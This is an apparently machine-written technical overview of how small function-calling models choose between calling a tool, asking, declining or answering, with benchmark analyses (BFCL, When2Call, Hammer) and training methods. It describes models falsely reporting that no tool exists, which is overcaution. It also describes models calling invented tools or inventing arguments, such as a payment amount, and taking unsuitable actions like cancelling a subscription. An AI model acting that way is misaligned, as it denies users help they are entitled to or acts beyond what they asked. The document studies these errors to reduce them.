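# Invented tool calls and false missing-tool reports in small function-calling models

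## Tool calls, small models and the correct response to each request

A tool call, also known as a function call, is structured text in which a language model names a function and gives its arguments, so that ordinary software can run the function. Tool calls let a model fetch a forecast, search a company's records or send an email. Small language models, which here means those with up to about eight billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training), can make such calls on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, but they are less reliable at judging when to make one. If a request is vague, or if no available tool can serve it, a small model may call a function that does not exist, invent a missing detail, or run a tool that cannot do the job. Some models also make the opposite mistake and tell the user that no tool is available when one is.

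### From request to result

Suppose a developer builds an assistant with a single tool, `get_weather`, which needs a city and a date. The developer first writes a tool definition, which gives the function's name, a sentence on what it does, and its parameters:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Returns the forecast for one city on one day.",
 "parameters": {"city": {"type": "string"}, "date": {"type": "string"}},
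 "required": ["city", "date"]}
```

The program that runs the assistant pastes this text into the prompt, ahead of the user's message. A user then types "What will the weather be in Oslo on 12 March?" The model reads the definition and the question together and writes:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "12 March"}}
```

The call has no effect outside the model until the surrounding program runs it. The program finds the call in the model's output, looks up `get_weather` in its table of functions, runs the code and adds the result, say "4 °C, rain", to the conversation. It then runs the model again, and the model turns the result into a sentence for the user. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes this as the typical setup and notes that the tools in the prompt may differ from those the model saw in training. For example, a model trained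 on weather tools may be deployed on a shop's help desk that has none.

*STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, defines the task formally. The model receives a context containing the user's query and a set of functions F = {f₁, …, f_N}. It must generate a sequence of calls P = (p₁, …, p_n) that solves the query, or reply in natural language if the query needs no call. In these terms, an invented tool call is one whose function name is not in F. The model can produce such a name unless the program restricts its output, because it generates function names piece by piece, like any other text.

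### Why developers use small models

One reason to use a small model is privacy, since a model on the user's own device can read messages and calendar entries without sending them to a server. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, list more control and a lower risk of data loss as the advantages of smaller open models that run locally. Another reason is cost. Ni and colleagues at Alibaba identify the computing expense of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters as the obstacle to both on-device use and large-scale services. A local model also works without a connection and avoids the delay of a network round trip, which adds up when one request takes several calls. Four billion parameters stored at four bits each take up about two gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold.

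Small models also benefit more from tools because, as Ross and colleagues note, they store less knowledge than larger ones. Every model needs a tool to get tomorrow's forecast, but a large model can often give a town's population from memory where a one-billion-parameter model would have to guess. The developer of a small assistant therefore has reason to give it more tools, though each one adds another option that the model could choose wrongly.

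### What a correct response looks like

With only `get_weather` in the list, four requests call for four different responses. The last column gives a typical mistake on each.

| Request | Correct response | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| "What will the weather be in Oslo on 12 March?" | Call `get_weather` with Oslo and 12 March | "I have no access to weather information" (false missing-tool report) |
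| "Will it rain on 12 March?" | Ask which city (clarifying question) | Call `get_weather` with London and 12 March (invented argument) |
| "Book me a train to Oslo on 12 March." | Say that no available tool can book trains (justified decline) | Call `book_train` (invented tool), or call `get_weather` with Oslo and 12 March (unsuitable call) |
| "What does 'overcast' mean?" | Answer directly | Call `get_weather` for some city or other |

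The right response depends on the tool definition and the earlier conversation as much as on the request. Both parameters of `get_weather` are required, so the model can't make a valid call without a city. If the developer had made the city optional, with the phone's location as the default, asking for it would only annoy the user. And if the user had mentioned Oslo two messages earlier, the model should use that as the city and make the call.

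Declining is the easiest response for developers to leave out of their instructions. Ni and colleagues' example prompt has three rules: answer directly if no function is needed, ask if information is missing, and otherwise call a function. It has no rule for when none of the listed functions fits, even though the example is such a case. The user wants a technical trading indicator for Apple shares, and the two tools fetch company earnings and generate fake credit-card numbers.

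Small models can do badly even when the correct response is to answer directly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grade-school arithmetic problems, first alone and then with an optional Python interpreter. On the problems that Llama 3.2 3B solved at least half of the time unaided, its accuracy was 88.6% without the interpreter and 39.4% with it. Selecting problems on which the unaided model happened to do well would cause some drop, but hardly one of 49 points. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.6 points on problems selected in the same way, so the drop varies greatly between models.

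Ross and colleagues use the same four types of response in their test, but every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

### What each error costs

An invented tool is the easiest error to catch. The program looks up `book_train`, finds nothing and returns an error message, and the user loses a few seconds. The harm can be greater if the model then outputs a false booking confirmation, or if the program instead runs the real function with the closest name.

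Invented arguments pass that check because London is a valid city, so the weather tool returns a forecast without an error. An attentive user will see the wrong city in the reply. But if the tool is `send_money(recipient, amount)`, the request is "Pay Anna for dinner", and the model invents the amount, the money leaves the account before anyone reads the reply.

Unsuitable calls are just as hard for software to detect, since the function exists and the arguments are valid. For example, a user might ask to pause a subscription when the only related tool is `cancel_subscription`, and the model cancels it. A similar mistake with a forecast tool only wastes one lookup.

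A false missing-tool report changes no data and spends no money. It also does not appear in the call log, so a developer who counts failed calls will miss it. But a user who wants to freeze a stolen bank card, and is wrongly told that the assistant cannot do it, loses time in which the thief could use the card.

How bad an error is therefore depends largely on whether the function only reads something or also changes something. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) uses this distinction to sort the 160 functions in the multi-turn conversations of the standard public test of tool calling. A clarifying question adds one message, which is a large burden for a forecast but a very small one for a bank transfer, so a developer might reasonably want the same model to guess when fetching a forecast and ask before transferring money.

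### How training changes the choice

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and correct responses, adjusting the weights to make each piece of the correct response more likely. If every example ends in a call, the model learns to call. Ni and colleagues warn that very small models tend to memorise particular patterns of tool use instead of generalising from them. In their trial, plain SFT lowered the overall score of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 47.3% to 44.6% on the standard test, and from 27.2% to 2.1% on a second test with a strict output format.

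LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For "Will it rain on 12 March?" the better one could be "Which city?" and the worse one a call with London filled in. A common form, direct preference optimisation, minimises

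loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

where Δ(y) is the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives response y, divided by the probability that it gave y before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the model moves towards the better response and away from the worse one. SFT on correct responses alone has no term that names the mistake to avoid.

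In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Ni and colleagues draw eight attempts per prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. Their rule gives −1 to any badly formed response, including a call to a function outside the list or with a parameter that the definition lacks. Well-formed responses earn between 0 and 1, according to their similarity to a reference answer. A well-formed call with an invented city earns 0 when the reference answer is a question, so the rule discourages an invented city much less than an invented tool, even though software has more trouble catching the invented city. The method still worked on the standard test. Together with distillation (training the small model to match a larger model's output probabilities), it brought the 0.6-billion-parameter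 model to 51.7%.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a model

That standard test is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its main measure is call accuracy. A program parses the model's call into a syntax tree, with the function at the top and the arguments beneath, and compares each part with the accepted answers. The program does not have to run the function, so the method extends easily to thousands of functions.

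The benchmark is now in its fourth version. According to the project's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, V1 had single, multiple and parallel calls. V2 added "live" functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users. V3 added multi-turn conversations, some with a tool or a detail withheld. V4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. The older parts remain in V4, so a 2026 paper may report scores on items from 2024.

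Two further measures concern the decision to call at all. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, relevance detection tests whether a model invokes functions when appropriate, and irrelevance detection tests whether it abstains when calls are unnecessary. Any call passes the relevance test, even a wrong one, and any response without a call passes the irrelevance test. In one irrelevance item, reproduced in *BFCL-v4* from EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only tool computes body mass index. A model passes if it answers 25 square metres, says that it has no suitable tool, gets the area wrong or writes nothing.

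A model that calls a function on every request therefore scores 100% on relevance and 0% on irrelevance, and a model that never calls one scores the reverse. Some real models come close to one extreme or the other. Sassella and colleagues ran V3 on a range of open models, and four of their results show why neither kind of score means much alone. Call accuracy here is measured on the curated, single-turn items.

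| Model | Call accuracy | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva-7B | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 79.1% |

Minerva-7B, which has no training in tool calling, made no correct calls but got a nearly perfect irrelevance score. Its overall score, an average of four categories, was 25.0%, slightly above the 24.5% of FastwebMIIA-7B, which got some calls right. The other three models in the table are within two points of each other on call accuracy but up to 46 points apart on irrelevance, so a developer could not use call accuracy to judge how often each one calls a useless tool.

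The comparison is imperfect because Sassella and colleagues gave the tool definitions to the Llama models as plain text and to Qwen3-4B through its built-in format, reporting results for whichever format worked better overall. The format can greatly affect scores. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model of undisclosed size, scored 88.5% on irrelevance with the built-in format and 45.4% with plain text.

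Relevance scores have a different weakness because they come from very few items. EvalScope counts 1,124 irrelevance items in V4 and only 16 relevance items. If the two sets were pooled, a model that never called anything would score 98.6%. Earlier versions had a few more relevance items. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the leaderboard of September 2024, in which every relevance score is a multiple of 1/41: 97.56% is 40 out of 41, 95.12% is 39 and 92.68% is 38. Some scores published in 2026 move in steps of 1/18. A relevance set of 18 would also fit the irrelevance counts, since Sassella and colleagues list 1,122 irrelevance items in V3, two fewer than in V4.

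With 16 items, each request is worth 6.25 percentage points. A model that makes a call on 15 of them scores 93.75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99%. Even in the 2024 table, the gap between GPT-4 at 97.56% and the 1.5-billion-parameter Hammer model at 92.68% is only two requests. EvalScope marks the relevance test as not counted in V4's final score, which seems right because a test this small can identify a model that almost never makes calls but can show little else.

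### Large models call irrelevant tools too

The same GPT-4 model scored 97.56% on relevance but only 61.35% on irrelevance, below the 72.18% of Hammer's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models have since improved, but they still call tools that don't help. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran BFCL's irrelevance test on what they call top-tier models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from late 2025. On average, these models abstained on 80.2% of the requests and called a useless tool on the other 19.8%. The open-source models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, called one on 37.5%.

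Zeng and colleagues attribute the needless calls to weak reasoning, but this part of their study only counts the calls and does not test that explanation. Model size alone does not explain the pattern. Qwen3-4B scored 79.1% in the run by Sassella and colleagues, about level with the top-tier average. The two teams ran their tests separately, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, but a four-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to refrain from calling an irrelevant tool about as often as those much larger models did.

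## When2Call: choosing whether to call, ask or decline

Ross and colleagues built When2Call to distinguish between responses that don't call a tool, because BFCL's irrelevance test accepts all of them. Each item pairs a request with four possible replies: one calls a tool, one asks the user a question, one declines and one answers directly. The direct answer is never correct, because every request needs live information, a database or specialised software.

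### Three kinds of question from one source

Ross and colleagues started with questions that already had a correct call. They took the test questions from the live part of BFCL, which people wrote, and the training questions from APIGen, a public collection of machine-generated function-calling examples. A larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, then sorted the questions by what an answer would require. They removed questions that a model with broad knowledge could answer from memory or with a formula.

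The pipeline turns each remaining question into up to three items. In the `get_weather` example, the "call" item keeps the original question, "What will the weather be in Oslo on 12 March?", and the correct reply is the original call. For the "ask" item, the pipeline picks one required parameter, such as the city, and Mixtral rewrites the question without it, as in "Will it rain on 12 March?" Tools with only one required parameter get no "ask" item, because removing that parameter would leave almost nothing to ask about. For the "decline" item, Mixtral reads the tool definitions and writes a related question that none of the tools can answer, such as "What was the highest temperature ever recorded in Oslo?"

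The decline items are harder than most of BFCL's irrelevance items, where the tool often has nothing to do with the request. In one decline item, the assistant can look up student records and the user asks for the students' grades. SABEval, a later test, is stricter because it offers unsuitable tools whose parameters fit the request. Mixtral also wrote the incorrect replies to each question, so Ross and colleagues later had ready-made pairs for preference training.

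The test has 3,652 items. The correct reply is a call in 1,295 of them, a clarifying question in 1,062 and a justified decline in 1,295. Most items list two or more tools, 712 list one, and 258 list none.

### Scoring by probability or by a judge

The main scoring method does not ask the model to write anything. It measures how probable the model finds each of the four replies as a continuation of the prompt:

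score(y) = log P(y | prompt) / (length of y in bytes)

The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division, long replies would tend to lose because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole reply. Ross and colleagues chose this method over asking for a letter from (a) to (d) because the order of the options can sway a model's answer. They also put each call into the syntax the model was trained on.

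When2Call adds a second method because these probabilities were not available from closed models. The model writes its own reply, and GPT-4 Turbo sorts it into one of the four types without judging whether it is right. This version uses 300 of the questions, 100 for each correct type.

Because Mixtral wrote so much of the data, Ross and colleagues checked 50 samples of each type by hand. They report that 94% of the answers were good, but they give the figure for questions as 92% in one place and 82% in another. The 82% covers only the decline questions, since their checklist records faults in nine of those 50 and in none of the 50 ask questions. The combined rate is 91%. For three of the nine faulty questions, a direct answer is less wrong than the scoring assumes, because they could be partly answered without a tool.

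### What the small models chose

The scores below are for models with up to eight billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of When2Call items on which the model chose the correct reply. The last two columns come from BFCL. xLAM is a family of models trained specifically for tool calling.

| Model | When2Call accuracy | Chose a call with no tools listed | Call accuracy | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
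| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.1% | 43% | 13.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5% | 52% | 37.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 67% | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 53.5% | 20% | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 52.6% | 23% | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.9% | 23% | 54.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.9% | 21% | 64.1% | 51.4% |
| xLAM 1B | 45.7% | 40% | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 42.7% | 24% | 58.3% | 79.8% |

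When no tools were listed, so that any call would be to an invented tool, Llama 3.2 3B still gave a call the highest probability on 52% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 3B did so on 23%. This is an indirect measure of invention, because the models only compared ready-made replies and did not have to make up a function name themselves. The rates are based on 258 questions, so differences of a few points among the Qwen models mean little, but the gap between the two 3B models is far too large to be chance.

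xLAM 7B has the best irrelevance detection in the table and the worst When2Call accuracy. It often avoids a useless call and then gives the wrong reply instead. Ross and colleagues published tables of which reply each model chose for each kind of question, and these show how differently the families go wrong. They cover only the larger models, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama has to stand in for its family here.

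| Model | Calls when it should call | Asks when it should ask | When it should decline: calls | asks | answers | declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 4% | 80% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 64% | 37% | 46% | 13% | 4% |
| xLAM 7B | 58% | 60% | 24% | 44% | 19% | 13% |

Llama calls a tool nearly every time. Qwen can ask for a missing detail but hardly ever says that it can't help. When it should decline, the 7B model asks a question half the time, and the user then supplies another detail for a task that no tool can do. xLAM 7B often doesn't call a tool when it should, and on 30% of the supported requests it asks for information instead.

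### Why larger models did no better

Call accuracy rises steeply with model size, from 22.9% for the smallest Qwen model to 69.3% for the 72B one, but When2Call accuracy does not. The 72B model scored 49.2%, below the 0.5B model's 53.5%. Among the Llama models, the published F1 score (an average that weighs each type of reply equally) jumps from 16.6 at 8B to 37.8 at 70B, but the second figure looks like an error in the table. Recomputed from the 70B model's choices, its F1 is 17.6, and 37.8 is its plain accuracy before the correction for length.

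Ross and colleagues do not establish the cause of this result, but they suspect the training data. The public datasets contain many examples of calling a listed tool and few of asking or declining, so a larger model trained on them may get better at writing calls without learning when not to make one.

Part of the puzzle comes from using one accuracy figure for two different things, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, point out. A model may be unable to tell the requests that need a call from the rest, or it may tell them apart but be too ready or too reluctant to call. They borrow two measures from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

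d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of should-call items on which the model calls, and F is the share of the other items on which it calls. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model better separates should-call items from the others. A negative c means it leans towards calling, and a positive c means it leans against calling.

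On When2Call, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini were almost equally accurate (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the two kinds of item), but gemma rarely called a tool and Phi called one on most items. Across the 44 open models in their study, larger models in a family generally had better separation, at least on the study's own test, which ranked models much as When2Call did. Readiness to call did not follow size in the same way. On When2Call, c was +0.39 for Qwen3.5-2B, −0.71 for the 4B model and +0.06 for the 27B model. A developer who replaces a small model with a larger one from the same family may therefore get better separation but more useless calls.

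Applying the same formulas to Ross and colleagues' published choices gives a d′ of about 1.6 for the 70B Llama and about 0.8 for xLAM 7B. So although Llama calls almost every time and xLAM looks far more careful, Llama separates the two kinds of request better, and its problem is mostly that it calls too readily.

### Training on correct replies and on pairs

Ross and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in two NVIDIA base models, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B. They trained three versions of each, all partly on general instruction and chat data to preserve the models' other abilities.

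The baseline was trained with SFT on existing tool-calling datasets, balanced across single calls, multiple calls and answers written from tool results. The second version was trained with SFT on the same data plus the When2Call training set, which pairs each question with its correct reply. Results were best with two examples of calling for each example of asking or declining. Lin and colleagues had to set a similar ratio for their Hammer models. An earlier attempt, which paired tool definitions with unrelated questions, had raised the 4B model's When2Call score but made it call tools too rarely.

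The third version started from the baseline and added reward-aware preference optimisation, or RPO. Direct preference optimisation learns only which of two replies is better. RPO also uses how much better it is, according to a separate reward score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a family of such losses. One common form first turns the two gaps into probabilities:

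p = σ(β · [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

q = σ(η · [r(better) − r(worse)])

Here Δ and β mean the same as in direct preference optimisation, r is the reward score, and η sets its scale. The loss is then

loss = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose that the scaled reward gap is 2, so q is 0.88. Training pulls the two replies apart until p reaches 0.88 and then stops, whereas direct preference optimisation would continue to push. If the reward gap were infinite, q would be 1 and the loss would become the ordinary direct preference loss. Ross and colleagues do not report the rewards that they gave to their pairs. With the same gap for every pair, the method would amount to a softened version of direct preference optimisation.

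In half of the pairs, the better reply is the correct one for a When2Call question, and the worse reply is of an incorrect type chosen at random. In the other half, which is meant to protect the model's ability to call, both replies are calls, and the worse one lacks a required parameter, has a wrong value or omits one of several necessary calls. A call is the correct reply to 43% of the questions in the When2Call half, so calls are the better reply in roughly 71% of all pairs.

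| Model | Call accuracy | Irrelevance detection | When2Call accuracy | Chose a call with no tools listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 57.9% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 16% |
| 4B with SFT | 51.7% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 4.3% |
| 4B with RPO | 54.0% | 77.4% | 69.1% | 1.9% |
| 8B baseline | 62.2% | 36.3% | 49.1% | 19% |
| 8B with SFT | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.2% | 7.0% |
| 8B with RPO | 62.5% | 78.1% | 70.0% | 1.2% |

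Both methods nearly eliminated calls to unavailable tools. SFT lowered call accuracy by 6.2 points in the 4B model and 4.7 points in the 8B model. RPO lowered it by 3.9 points in the 4B model and did not lower it in the 8B model. RPO also improved irrelevance detection more than SFT did.

It's hard to say which part of the RPO recipe produced the improvement. The RPO version also trained on damaged calls, which were absent from the SFT version's data, in a separate stage after the baseline training. Ross and colleagues did not run direct preference optimisation on the same pairs, so the reward gaps may have contributed little.

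### When the training pays off

Whether the 4B model is better after training depends on how often users ask for something that no tool can do. Let u be the share of such requests, and suppose that every error costs the same. The expected share of correct decisions is then

(1 − u) × call accuracy + u × irrelevance detection

RPO loses 3.9 points on supported requests and gains 36.3 on unsupported ones. If u is the share of requests that are unsupported, RPO scores higher overall than the baseline when 36.3u > 3.9(1 − u), which means u must exceed 3.9/40.2, or about 9.7%. SFT loses 6.2 points and gains 26.4, so it needs u above 6.2/32.6, or about 19%. The SFT model is not the best of the three for any mix of requests, because the RPO model scores higher on both kinds.

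The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If a useless call does five times as much harm as a failed supported request, as could well be the case for an assistant that cancels subscriptions, the RPO model's threshold falls to about 2%. If it does a fifth as much harm, as could well be the case for an assistant that only reads forecasts, the threshold rises to about 35%.

The 3.9-point loss is also uncertain. BFCL's live set supplied 1,295 of the call items in When2Call, and with about that many questions, the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly eight points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold could then be as high as about 17%.

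On When2Call, RPO made the 8B model less likely to choose a call when one was needed, although its BFCL results suggest no loss. On the 1,295 supported requests, the baseline chose the call 1,261 times and the RPO model 992 times. False missing-tool reports rose from 7 to 138, or almost 11% of these requests, while SFT produced only 9. On the decline items, where the tools are close to what the user wants, useless calls fell from 537 to 106. If these choices reflected real behaviour, more than 38% of requests would have to be unsupported for RPO to reduce the total number of missed and useless calls.

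Calculated from the published choices, the separation measure d′ is about 1.8 for the 8B baseline, 1.9 after SFT and 1.7 after RPO, while c moves from −1.0 to −0.2 to +0.1. Training therefore made the model much less likely to call, without making it better at picking out the requests that needed a call. But it got better at choosing between the other replies, and correct declines rose from 218 to 850. On BFCL's easier mismatches, the 8B model avoided far more useless calls after training, with no loss of call accuracy.

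BFCL probably measures lost calls better than When2Call does, because in BFCL the model writes its own response. In When2Call the model chooses among fixed texts, and training may have raised the probability of the "can't help" text simply because its wording is familiar.

### Familiar phrasing and other limits

Ross and colleagues note that Mixtral wrote the replies in both the training set and the test, so a trained model could learn Mixtral's way of asking and declining along with the decision. They checked how much this matters by comparing scores from the fixed replies with scores from the judge. The untrained baselines got similar F1 scores from both methods, but the 4B RPO model scored 51.0 with fixed replies and 64.3 with the judge, and the 8B model scored 52.4 and 66.1. They conclude that the fixed replies can understate what a trained model does, and they recommend the judge for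 such models.

However, the two sets of F1 scores may not be on the same scale. In the fixed-reply version, a model that chooses the direct answer even once gets a zero for that reply type averaged into its score, so it can't score above 75. The published scores for the 8B models match this calculation. The judge's scores for the GPT-4 models can't have included such a zero, because GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 64.6 would then be impossible at its accuracy of 64.3%. Leaving out the zero would raise the 4B RPO model's fixed-reply score from 51.0 to 68.0. If its judged score also left out the zero, the model did slightly worse under the judge than with fixed replies.

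The 8B RPO model's judged score of 66.1 is level with GPT-4 Turbo's and a little above GPT-4o's 61.3 on the same 300 questions. BFCL's irrelevance items provide better evidence that the training generalises, since Mixtral wrote neither the requests nor any replies to them. Both RPO models improved by more than 36 points on those items.

A model could also take a shortcut by learning to ask or decline whenever a question sounds like Mixtral wrote it. Mixtral wrote or rewrote every request that calls for those responses, while every supported request is an original.

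When2Call also always counts a direct answer as wrong. Ross and colleagues removed arithmetic and general-knowledge questions to ensure this, and they acknowledge that the benchmark covers only one kind of tool use. A phone assistant gets many requests that the model could handle alone, where a call improves accuracy but takes time. Training on When2Call gives a model no examples in which answering directly is right.

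Two newer tests cover that choice. When2Tool, from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), counts a model's correct final answers and its tool calls on easy, medium and hard tasks, so a developer can see whether a change removes only unnecessary calls or all calls. A framework paper, also titled *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), compares each model's answers with and without a tool. Several models called a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, including problems they could solve without it and where using it made the result worse.

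### Newer models on the same questions

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on When2Call, five of them with at most eight billion parameters, and used a judge to classify their free-form replies. The first two columns below give the share of call and ask items that each model handled correctly. The last column is an upper limit, calculated by assuming that the model was right every time it said it couldn't help.

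| Model | Calls when it should call | Asks when it should ask | Declines when it should decline, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6% | 2.3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 5.6% | 14% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0% | 41.7% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% | 37.8% | 36% |

The Gemma models, like the older Llama ones, call a tool almost every time. Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, is more balanced but still chooses correctly on fewer than 40% of the items where it should ask. Speech input does not remove the bias toward calling. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted the 300 judge questions to audio, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni was right on 92.7% of the items that needed a call and 43.9% of those that did not.

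Shi and colleagues tried to correct this in the prompt by adding one sentence that told the model to ask before acting if the request lacked necessary details. Qwen3.5-4B then asked on 77% of the ask items, up from 38%, but its correct decisions to call fell from 96% to 68%. Ministral 3 8B's correct decisions to call fell from 92% to 36%. Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason before it replied worked better. In a separate run, this raised correct questions from 36% to 59% and lowered correct decisions to call by less than one percentage point.

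To find out where the tendency to call comes from, Shi and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-4B with the version released before instruction tuning. The earlier version called a tool on 64% of the ask items, and the finished model did so on 60%. So instruction tuning did not create the tendency in this model, but it did little to remove it. This makes it harder to blame tool-calling datasets for having too few examples of asking and declining, unless pretraining already included similar data.

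## Hammer: misleading function names and training examples with no right tool

Before When2Call appeared, some developers were already adding examples of declining to call a tool to their training data. Lin and colleagues, at the phone maker OPPO and two universities, did this for Hammer, a family of models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters released in October 2024. They fine-tuned Qwen models on APIGen's 60,000 examples of tool calls, but replaced some function and parameter names with random strings and added 7,500 examples from which they had removed the correct tool. Later teams adopted both ideas, and *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of models with fewer than two billion parameters, cites Hammer for them.

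### What happens when the names change

xLAM 7B's uneven benchmark scores prompted the work. The model scored 79.4% on BFCL, slightly more than two rival models, but only 76.9% on Seal-Tools, a benchmark of about 4,000 machine-generated tools, where the rivals scored 91.1% and 92.7%. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model relied on names it had seen in training. A function called `parse_data` may read different file formats in different programs, and a model that has always seen `timeout` as a number of seconds may write 10 for a tool that expects "10s".

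To test this, they replaced the names in Seal-Tools with random strings and left the descriptions intact. The conference version, *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025), gives the outcomes for 294 requests, all of which had a suitable tool. A "wrong rejection" means the model treated every tool as irrelevant.

| Names replaced | xLAM 1.3B: correct | xLAM 1.3B: wrong rejections | Hammer-1.5B: correct | Hammer-1.5B: wrong rejections |
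|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 37 | 228 | 3 |
| Functions | 174 | 38 | 213 | 1 |
| Parameters | 148 | 61 | 213 | 4 |
| Both | 133 | 70 | 212 | 8 |

xLAM fell from 64% correct to 45%, although the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Parameter names mattered more than function names. Of the 54 correct answers that xLAM lost, 33 became wrong rejections, so the main effect of unfamiliar names was that the model missed a tool it had in front of it.

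Elsewhere, the paper presents the first row as the result of the 7B models, but the counts fit xLAM 1.3B better. They give a score of 90.74 for choosing the function, which is the published figure for xLAM 1.3B, while the figure for the 7B model is 78.97.

Hammer lost only 16 correct answers, but it had an advantage because it had been trained on random strings. The two models were also built on different base models, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

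Newer models still rely on tool names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing a wrong or non-existent tool rose from 22.7% to 50.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 19.4% to 47.5%. The rates for four recent strong models rose from 4–9% to 20–31%.

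Qi and colleagues also removed the tool list and sampled ten calls for each request. On average, a request's most common function name appeared in 61% to 78% of its samples, depending on the model. Errors stayed low when the real tool matched that name, and otherwise rose with how often the model produced it.

Qi and colleagues tried five published methods for reducing tool errors, and all five lowered the error rate when the tools had their original names but raised it when the tools were renamed. With a fine-tuning method called Gorilla, for example, Llama's error rate fell from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original tools but rose from 50.4% to 58.9% on the renamed ones. None of the five methods masks names during training, as Hammer does, so the study didn't test Hammer's approach.

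### Function masking

Suppose that a training example contains the request "What will the weather be in Oslo over the next three days?" The tool definition and the label, which is the response the model should learn to give, look like this:

```
tool:  {"name": "get_weather",
        "description": "Returns the forecast for one city.",
        "parameters": {
          "city": {"description": "Name of the city."},
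          "days": {"description": "Number of days to cover.",
                   "default": 1}}}
label: [{"name": "get_weather",
         "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "days": 3}}]
```

Function masking turns them into this:

```
tool:  {"name": "q7RtKx2",
        "description": "Returns the forecast for one city.",
        "parameters": {
          "Zb4nWp": {"description": "Name of the city."},
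          "mT93cLdaE": {"description": "Number of days to cover.
                         Default is 6."}}}
label: [{"name": "q7RtKx2",
         "arguments": {"Zb4nWp": "Oslo", "mT93cLdaE": 3}}]
```

The program first replaces every function and parameter name in the list with a random string of roughly 5 to 15 letters and digits. Next it adds a random default value to the parameter's description, so that the model has to read the default instead of remembering the usual one. Finally it puts the new names into the label. Without that last step, the example would teach the model to call an old name such as `get_weather`, which is no longer in the list.

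The request and the descriptions keep their wording, so the model can find the right tool only by comparing the two. It can't know the tool's name in advance and has to copy it from the list. Practice at copying should also discourage invented tools, but Lin and colleagues did not count invented names separately from other wrong choices, so their results can't confirm this.

### How much to mask

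Real tools usually have meaningful names, and a model that ignored them would lose useful information. Lin and colleagues therefore masked about a third of the examples before each pass through the data.

Hammer compares different masking ratios by training Qwen2-1.5B for one pass on Seal-Tools and testing it on Seal-Tools and on API-Bank, a benchmark with other tools. Heavy masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but helped on API-Bank, so a developer whose tools will never change may do better with little or no masking. But because training stopped after one pass, the experiment can't show whether the heavily masked models would have caught up on Seal-Tools with more passes.

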